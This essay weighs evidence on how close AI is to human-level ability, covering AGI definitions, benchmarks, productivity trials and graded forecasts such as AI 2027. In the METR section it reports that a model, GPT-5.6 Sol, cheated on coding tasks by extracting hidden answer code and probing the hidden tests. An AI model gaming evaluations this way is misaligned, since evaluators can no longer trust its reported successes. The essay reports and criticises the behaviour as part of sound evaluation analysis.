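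Current AI use fits the framework. In a post reported by Business Today, Karpathy estimates that 6 billion people have barely touched a language model and that about 20 million, a quarter of one per cent of the world's population, use the best ones professionally for programming and mathematics. He adds that most professionals see only a "modest uplift". But the numbers would look the same in the early months of a very fast change, so they don't yet show which view is right. If several large industries rebuilt themselves around AI within three or four years, either the framework would be wrong or its exception would have arrived. That exception could excuse almost any failure, so it should be defined in advance.

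### A vague term

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender object to the question itself. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their interests. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that he has no short definition. According to a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the test was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think the vagueness helps the companies, because a promise of AGI attracts public money and discourages regulation, and nobody can show that the promise has been broken.

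Hanna and Bender are right that there is confusion about what AGI means. But anyone who accepts their argument that the term is too vague has to give up saying that AGI is decades away, as well as saying that it is imminent. Hanna and Bender don't quite keep to this themselves. They write that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology", but they could only be certain of that if the term were clear enough to rule some technologies out. They also describe a chatbot as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That is a claim about today's systems, and it needs the kind of evidence that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors try to give.

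Chen and colleagues reply that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. People can tell that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't, without knowing exactly where general intelligence begins. This answers the charge that the concept is meaningless, but it doesn't help much with systems that fall between the clear cases, and the argument about current AI is about such systems.

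A better answer is to drop the word and state the test. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, with its 90th-percentile professional and its limit on cost, is precise enough to forecast. The $100 billion clause is too, but a company could earn that much from a product nobody would call intelligent, so precision isn't enough. Hanna and Bender's claim about the word concerns how people talk, so no experiment could refute it. But it loses its force against anyone who says what they mean by AGI before saying how far off it is.

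## What do tests show about the distance to human level?

A test covers only certain tasks, so a model can do very well on one test and poorly on another. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra got an almost perfect score on games it had never seen, but its work was as good as a paid freelancer's on only about one project in five.

### Games without instructions

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzles with no instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying actions and seeing what changes. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize, the foundation that publishes the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore records how many actions a player uses as well as whether the player finishes.

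ARC Prize set a human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't chosen for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the standard is probably a bit higher than a typical player's ability.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran the same model in two harnesses (software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts). In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote down and lost the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness preserved that reasoning and compressed the record when it grew too long, using features OpenAI had designed for its own models.

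Memory affected Astra's scores much more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" but 17.5% with it set to "low", which would be very odd if the scores measured only intelligence.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing models, because that harness treats every company's model alike. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. A critic could also reasonably point out that engineers had to supply memory here, which is one of the things Demis Hassabis says current models lack. That point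 applies to the model alone, though, and customers buy the model and its harness together.

Mixing scores from the two harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, to this mistake, which TNW acknowledges making in its own coverage. In the Standard harness alone, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The memory features don't explain the whole difference either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that they tripled Sol's score. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, far below Astra's 99.9% with the same features, though OpenAI may have used a different set of games.

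Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose listed score is 30.16%. The company is advertising its product, but if the result holds up on the unpublished games, Astra wasn't the only model whose score depended mostly on the software around it.

The most surprising result is that Astra, in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it solved a game. This is good evidence against the claim that AI always needs far more experience than a person to learn something new. Astra had trained on a huge amount of data beforehand, but the human players also had decades of experience.

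ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Developers could also prepare for this kind of puzzle, since anyone can play the public games. Critics can therefore still argue that benchmarks don't measure generality, but it is harder for them to argue that these models can't cope with anything unfamiliar.

### How long a task can be

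METR's time horizon is about work that people get paid for, and its hours are a skilled person's, not the model's. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR records how consistently a model completes each one, then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

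P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2.

The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same curve. For 80%, (*t*/*h*)^*b* has to equal 0.25. If *b* is 1 (an invented value), a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two and a half hours, a 90% horizon of 67 minutes and a 99% horizon of six minutes. Someone who quotes ten hours to show how capable the model is and someone who quotes six minutes to show how unreliable it is could both be reading the same curve correctly. (With so few tasks, nobody could measure the 99% point well.)

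Even the 50% figure is uncertain. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a much worse problem in June 2026, because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with that harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

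METR (2026) calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

- Cheating counts as failure: 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- METR discards the cheating attempts: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Cheating counts as success: over 270 hours.

The estimates are so far apart because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If Sol fails many of those tasks, the curve falls to 50% within the range that METR tested. If it passes nearly all of them, the curve is still above 50% at the longest tasks, and the estimate has to be extrapolated to work far longer than anything in the suite. Discarding the attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

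The lowest estimate is the most useful for an employer, who still doesn't have the program they ordered if Sol cheats. It may understate Sol's capability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. The highest estimate isn't a sensible measure of usefulness to an employer or of capability. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had the right to review the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

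The episode gives sceptics a better argument than a low score would have. A model that can find a hidden answer key clearly has impressive abilities, but its successes need checking, and the checks must be good enough to detect attempts to get around them.

### Apple's puzzles

Many people treated *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, as proof that language models can't reason. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles because they could make each one harder in small steps without changing its rules, and because a simulator could check every move.

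The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

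The models did well on puzzles up to a certain size and almost always failed on larger ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but models failed at around eight disks, which take 255. Near the size where they began to fail, the models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, didn't help. Claude also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which needs just 11 moves.

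The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the models were running into limits on how much they could write. At 10 tokens a move, an allowance of 64,000 tokens runs out at 12 or 13 disks. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues instead that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues described in their response. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves, so the models were getting the puzzle wrong before length could matter.

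Lawsen's other objection was correct. A boat for three people can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, and the Apple team had marked the models as failing for not solving those versions. The team later dropped those versions and the towers of more than 12 disks, and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had little trouble with the boat for two, where Claude had failed. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the River Crossing failures weren't a general limit of reasoning models, even in 2025. The Tower of Hanoi results held up better. When the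 researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of long answers, Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) kept to eight disks or fewer and reports that no answer hit the length limit.

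Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The models know the method, but writing the program doesn't show that they can carry out the steps themselves, because the program is a textbook exercise they have probably seen many times.

A sudden collapse needn't mean that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle. If it has a constant 0.99 probability of making each move correctly, and errors are independent, it completes 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves (ten disks) about once in 30,000 attempts. But with a constant error rate, a model that succeeds 95% of the time over 31 moves should succeed about 66% of the time over 255. The Apple models did much worse, so errors must become more common as the sequence gets longer. *A model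 of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same collapse with relabelled disks and attributes it to small random errors that accumulate, not to a failure of reasoning.

If that is right, better bookkeeping should fix the problem, and for this puzzle it did. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that prompts the model for each step separately, discards suspicious answers, and repeats the prompt until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If the model is right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake when wrong, the chance that the wrong answer wins a vote is 1/(1 + 99^*k*). With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four gives about 99%.

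Voting works this well because the harness divides the puzzle into a million small questions, each with a correct answer. Most jobs don't divide so neatly. The Apple paper is therefore decent evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't reliably follow long procedures unaided, but poor evidence about the distance to human level, partly because it has no human baseline. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves if they had to write them out with no disks in front of them.

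### Programmers with and without AI

Performance on puzzles doesn't show whether AI saves people time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools, so a difference in average time couldn't come from developers saving AI for the easy ones.

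Before they began, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

METR (2025) thought the trial was stronger evidence that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows programmers down. That seems right, although people often quote the trial for the slowdown. The slowdown was found among skilled people working on code they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025. The misjudgement is harder to blame on old tools, and it casts doubt on the many surveys and testimonials in which users say how much time AI saves them.

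METR started a new experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

METR also thinks the new figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a fifth of the new developers' work was missing for this reason, and AI would have halved the time it took, the overall saving would have been about 13% (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50), not 4%. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead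 of $150, probably put off some people too, and participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long anything took.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for some of this and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate. METR concludes only that developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025.

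Some programmers' refusal to work without AI shows that they like it, but not that it makes them faster, since the first group also felt faster and were slower. One participant compared the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Programmers may like AI because it makes the work less tiring or lets them attempt different things, which are real benefits that timing tasks doesn't measure.

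The trial compares people working with AI to people working without it, so it doesn't measure how close AI is to human level. A system that was a poor assistant in early 2025 could still be good enough to replace a person two years later. The trial does show that an AI with impressive abilities can fail to save an expert any time, and that the expert may not notice.

### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how much real freelance work AI agents can complete without human help. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans, audio editing and data analysis. For each one, the agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work.

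Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200, so a few large jobs pull up the averages. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

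Manus, the best agent at launch, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Nearly half of the failures were of amateur quality, and over a third were incomplete. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the newest results, from 10 November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8%, one project fewer, for GPT-6 Astra.

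The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in a little over a year, which roughly matches the Center for AI Safety's claim of a doubling every three months. The percentage can't double twice more, since it would pass 100. Part of the rise comes from better harnesses rather than better models. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. These changes probably give a better picture of what the models can do.

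The human evaluators are essential. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of the projects, while people had passed it on 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce pictures of it. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, which AI systems are still bad at. Companies that use AI to check AI work could easily overestimate how much of it is usable.

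The index also shows that a METR time horizon of three hours or three days in software is little evidence that a model can do a three-hour job in another field. In the index, models don't succeed less often on projects that take people longer. They can finish some digital art in minutes where a person would need hours, but they can't transcribe music that a professional would write down quickly.

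The index excludes work that requires talking to the client and projects whose results take a long time to judge, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. But human level on this test is probably below 100%, because a second competent freelancer, given the same brief, would sometimes produce something worse than the first.

If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project in July, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at its 15.8% success rate, more than the average freelancer charged. At a 41.3% success rate, the same spending works out to about $363 per acceptable result. That is below the average price of a project but above the median, and the client still has to check which results are acceptable. For many small jobs, hiring the freelancer would still have been the better deal. That could change within months if the success rate keeps rising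 or the models get cheaper.

### What each result supports

The table uses the latest result for each measure.

| Measure | Capability | Reliability | Economic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Strong evidence that Astra can learn small, unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people need | High on these games when the harness preserves its reasoning, much lower when it has only its notes | Almost none, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals |
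| METR's time horizon | Good evidence of long software tasks, but Sol's 5 to 40 hours is a rough range even when cheating counts as failure | The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, and cheating makes successes harder to trust | Indirect, since the value depends on the cost of checking and on the field |
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | Weak evidence about current systems, and no human standard | Good evidence that the models of 2025 made too many errors in long procedures, which voting can fix in some cases | Almost none |
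| METR's developer trials | Almost none, because they test people who use AI | Indirect, since the time includes fixing the AI's mistakes | Early 2025 tools slowed experts on familiar code; later tools probably help, by an unknown amount |
| Remote Labor Index | Strong evidence that Fable 5.2 can complete a wide range of paid projects | Low, with more than half of the projects below the freelancer's standard | The most direct evidence of the five, but only for self-contained computer work, and it leaves out the client's cost of checking |

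## How have past claims about AI's limits and promise turned out?

Readers can learn something about a forecaster by checking predictions whose dates have passed. Prominent people on both sides of this dispute have been badly wrong. Sceptics have said that language models could never learn things that the models then learned within about a year. Optimists have expected AI to surpass or replace people by dates that have since passed without this happening. But these cases are famous, several of them because the predictions failed, so counting them wouldn't show which side is more accurate.

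### Sceptical predictions

Yann LeCun made one of the few sceptical predictions that a single question could test. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he described pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explained this. He said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would therefore never learn it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could answer the question easily.

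Although the interview itself had put the answer into writing by then, models haven't just memorised LeCun's sentence, because they can also predict what happens to a cup when someone carries off the tray. He assumed that a model can learn a fact only if some text states it, but a model can also learn it from thousands of stories in which people carry trays and push trolleys. He now makes a different argument, that language models can't predict the physical world well enough to act in it, and the table example doesn't refute it.

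Most of LeCun's other warnings are harder to judge. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces a February 2023 post in which he wrote that house cats have far more common sense and understanding of the world than any language model. A year later he added that cats reason better than the biggest models. A cat is better at jumping onto a shelf, but, as Language Log points out, it can't summarise the news. LeCun named no task on which the two could compete, so he could keep making the claim whatever language models learned to do.

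Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind nearly all current AI. Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (*Nautilus*, March 2022) argued that bigger networks wouldn't have real comprehension or be trustworthy, and that researchers should combine them with an older kind of AI that works with explicit rules. ChatGPT came out eight months later, so the title was wrong if it meant that progress was about to stop. The claim that size alone wouldn't make the models reliable has held up much better.

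In March 2026 Marcus claimed to have been right that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, writing "and it hasn't". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said he would bet that there was another new architecture to find, as big an improvement as the one behind today's language models. Marcus treats this as a concession in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. But Altman can believe that a better design exists without believing that the present one will fail. No other method had led to AGI either, and someone who expects scaling to produce it in 2029 would agree that it hasn't yet.

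Marcus has also published predictions for each coming year, which are easier to check. For 2024 he expected several companies to match GPT-4, a price war, no solution to models making things up, and no massive advance. The first three came true. Whether the fourth did depends on how one judges o1 and o3, the reasoning models that OpenAI announced late that year. For 2025 he predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive and that companies would endlessly hype AI agents that were far from reliable. He was right about AGI on any demanding definition, but that was a safe prediction, because anyone who repeats it every year will be right until AGI arrives.

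### Optimistic predictions

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. *The Wire* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known AI forecasts, cites an August 2026 article that found AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them.

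Hinton was giving career advice as well as making a forecast about software. The advice would have been bad even if the forecast had been right, because radiologists do more than read scans. They also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and carry out some procedures. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. The clarification is fair, but a medical student who followed his advice in 2016 would have missed out on a career that still exists.

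Elon Musk has changed his forecast of when AI will surpass humans several times. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would "probably" be smarter than any single human "next year". At Davos in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027. That November, he took the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis to mean that superintelligence had arrived, which would make his latest forecast right. But a single proof, even if correct, is evidence of ability in mathematics, which is only a small part of being "smarter than any human".

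In his best-known prediction, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. The prediction failed for all code worldwide, but it was much closer for code at Anthropic, the company he runs. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's own June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, puts the share at over 80% of the code it merged in May. Either Cherny exaggerated or the two figures measure different things.

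Even if the 90% figure were accurate, we could infer little from it about how much work was left for people. A programmer might write no code herself and still spend all day deciding what to build, explaining it to a model, and reading through the result.

In *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, Wolfe (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we've been roughly right on technological predictions" and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects. This describes Amodei's prediction fairly well, but not Musk's, which was about the technology. It is also convenient for Altman, because it keeps the claims about his product and withdraws the ones that frightened people. Wolfe suggests that AI executives may have softened their warnings about jobs to avoid causing alarm, because they had been wrong, because they no longer needed the hype, or for all three reasons.

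Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares various forecasts with 18 months of progress and concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He writes that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have done pretty well. But waiting up to three times as long as promised matters a good deal to a firm deciding whether to hire. Todd isn't a neutral judge either, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he also reports that his own numbers for 2026 were too low.

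### *AI 2027* and its grades

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried much harder than any of these people to make claims that others could check. They complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and instead wrote a detailed story with numbers. In the story, AI agents are unreliable through 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in early 2027, and its AI systems then do the research that produces superintelligence by the end of that year.

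Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who led the writing of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that a reader who missed the earlier scenario's date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to praise its predecessor. The 2021 scenario also got some things wrong. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as he feared.

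The authors published their own grades in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace. A pace of 100% means that reality moved as fast as the story, and 50% means half as fast. The results varied a lot:

- The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.
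- The leading company's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.
- METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace in one version of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The last grade depends heavily on what counts as the prediction. The published graph seems the fairer choice because it was what readers saw in April 2025.

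Overall, the authors estimate that progress has been about 65% as fast as in the story. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first to keep one subject from dominating. To their credit, they chose a method that made their scenario look worse. In July 2026 they added a note raising the overall estimate to about 75%.

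In the story, AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between 28 and 44 months after, or from August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February the authors estimated a slightly later period than these calculations give, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

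The grades for the story's non-numerical predictions are less convincing. The authors say most of these predictions were on pace. One was that AI companies would have written documents setting out how their models should behave, which the authors admit was already true when they published the story. Another was that models would no longer have public outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which the authors call a potential counterexample. However, a footnote in the story had excluded incidents that users provoked, and it is unclear how far users provoked this one. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* adds that nobody can grade the claims about whether the models are safely under control until something goes badly wrong.

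### Criticism of the grading

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected test scores and data centres. It argued that uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the software side of AI research, was the most important part of the forecast because the leap predicted for 2027 depends on it. The authors had graded uplift at only 17%.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that the 17% was misleading. After publishing, they had learned that uplift in early 2025 was lower than they had believed, partly from METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down. To use invented numbers, suppose they had estimated uplift at 1.3 at the start of the year and predicted 1.6 by the end, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.35. Uplift would then be only 0.05 above their mistaken starting estimate, or 17% of the predicted rise of 0.3, even though it had really risen by 0.25,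 or 83% of the prediction. The critic thanked them and added two corrections to the post.

The reply explains the low grade, but the grade is still an educated guess because, as Lifland conceded, nobody can observe uplift directly. A reader also pointed out to AI Futures Project that users of one Anthropic model had reported speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%. If the authors didn't know the uplift when they wrote the story and can only guess at it now, any percentage given for it deserves little weight.

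Kokotajlo preferred to point to revenue, which people can observe and which had by then passed the story's prediction. He thinks customers wouldn't pay that much for systems that couldn't do useful work. Second Thoughts agreed that the sums were extraordinary for such a young technology, but found them very low for systems as good as the test scores imply. Both readings are reasonable, but only Kokotajlo's is about whether the story's prediction came true.

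A reader of Second Thoughts made a more important objection. *AI 2027* combines two stories, one in which things go on roughly as before until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over research and then most office work. The authors have only been able to grade the first. Many people who reject the second, including Marcus, would have predicted much the same for 2025. His forecast of overhyped and unreliable agents closely resembles the one in *AI 2027*. The early grades therefore show that the authors observe the industry carefully, but they are weak evidence for the sudden leap in the second story.

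People also disagree about what *AI 2027* was predicting. It now has a note saying that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* objects that the story was presented like a rigorous forecast although it was no author's median. In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the authors said that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he expected reality to be slower. If so, a pace of 65% or 75% is consistent with what he expected. But a title with a year in it was bound to make readers think the authors expected these events in that year, and the note correcting this came more than seven months after publication.

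### Why graders disagree

Two graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same events. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI systems would "function more like employees", and its own authors graded that passage as fairly accurate, citing the fast growth of Anthropic's coding agent. Part of the difference may come from who was grading, but both forecasts are vague enough that either grader could have defended the other's verdict. Altman's is even harder to grade because a statement that something "may" happen isn't false if it doesn't.

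The choice of predictions matters at least as much as the wording. The Ledger tracks the twelve most prominent forecasts it could find. By August 2026 it had judged five and marked one correct, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it marked wrong were Hinton's on radiologists, Musk's about 2025, Amodei's on code and Altman's on agents. None of the five is a sceptic's prediction, so LeCun's table doesn't count against anyone. Prominent forecasts are also likely to be extreme, and extreme forecasts fail more often.

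In any case, five predictions are too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy. Someone whose predictions come true half the time would have a 6/32 chance, or about 19%, of getting at most one of five right.

Forecasts whose deadlines have moved are harder to judge, because good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. R&D World reports Marcus as saying that he has been hearing for a quarter of a century that the field would solve its problems "next year with a little bit more data". If a forecaster gives every new date with the same confidence as the last, readers should ignore that confidence. Musk's dates seem to fit this pattern, at least from 2024 onwards.

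Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. By one account, he changed his median from 2027 to 2028 soon after *AI 2027* came out, and the group's forecasts lengthened further during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for the Automated Coder, the group's programming milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) reports that in November the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Movement in both directions suggests that the forecasters are responding to evidence, but the size of the changes also shows how uncertain each date was. Each published forecast should be scored separately, because it would be wrong to credit the forecasters with whichever version turns out best.

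If 2027 passes quietly, many people will say that this group is discredited. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi argues that it should lose some credibility but not all of it, just as Nate Silver would have lost some if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, since he had given Donald Trump a real chance. That is right about anyone who stated a probability near 50%. But Zvi also says that the people who dismiss the danger have been continuously wrong about AI's capabilities and that those who worry have been "shockingly accurate". He would need the kind of count that nobody has made to support that claim, and Marcus's yearly predictions don't fit the claim well.

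### A quotation without its date

A prediction can also become misleading when someone else repeats it. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) appeared in TechRadar on 3 October 2026. Its headline quotes Chollet as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The article doesn't date the remark, so a reader would naturally take it as his opinion of the industry in 2026.

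Chollet said that OpenAI had set back AI research progress in an interview that Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024) dates to 11 June 2024. Benzinga's *Google Engineer Says Sam Altman-Led OpenAI Set Back AI Research Progress* quotes his estimate of the delay as "quite a few years probably like five to 10 years", though its headline omits "probably". His reasons were that OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their best research and had drawn money and attention away from alternatives to language models.

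Much had changed by the time TechRadar repeated the claim. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 far outperformed earlier models on Chollet's own test of unfamiliar puzzles. An analysis in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* says that o3 overcame earlier models' trouble with novelty by searching through possible lines of reasoning while it worked. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did very well on the newest version of the test. A month later, Afifi-Sabet still told readers that no language model had come close on that version.

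None of this shows that Chollet was wrong in 2024. Nobody can test whether AGI would have come sooner without OpenAI, and his complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on any score. But his views from before o3 and Astra don't show what he thinks of either.

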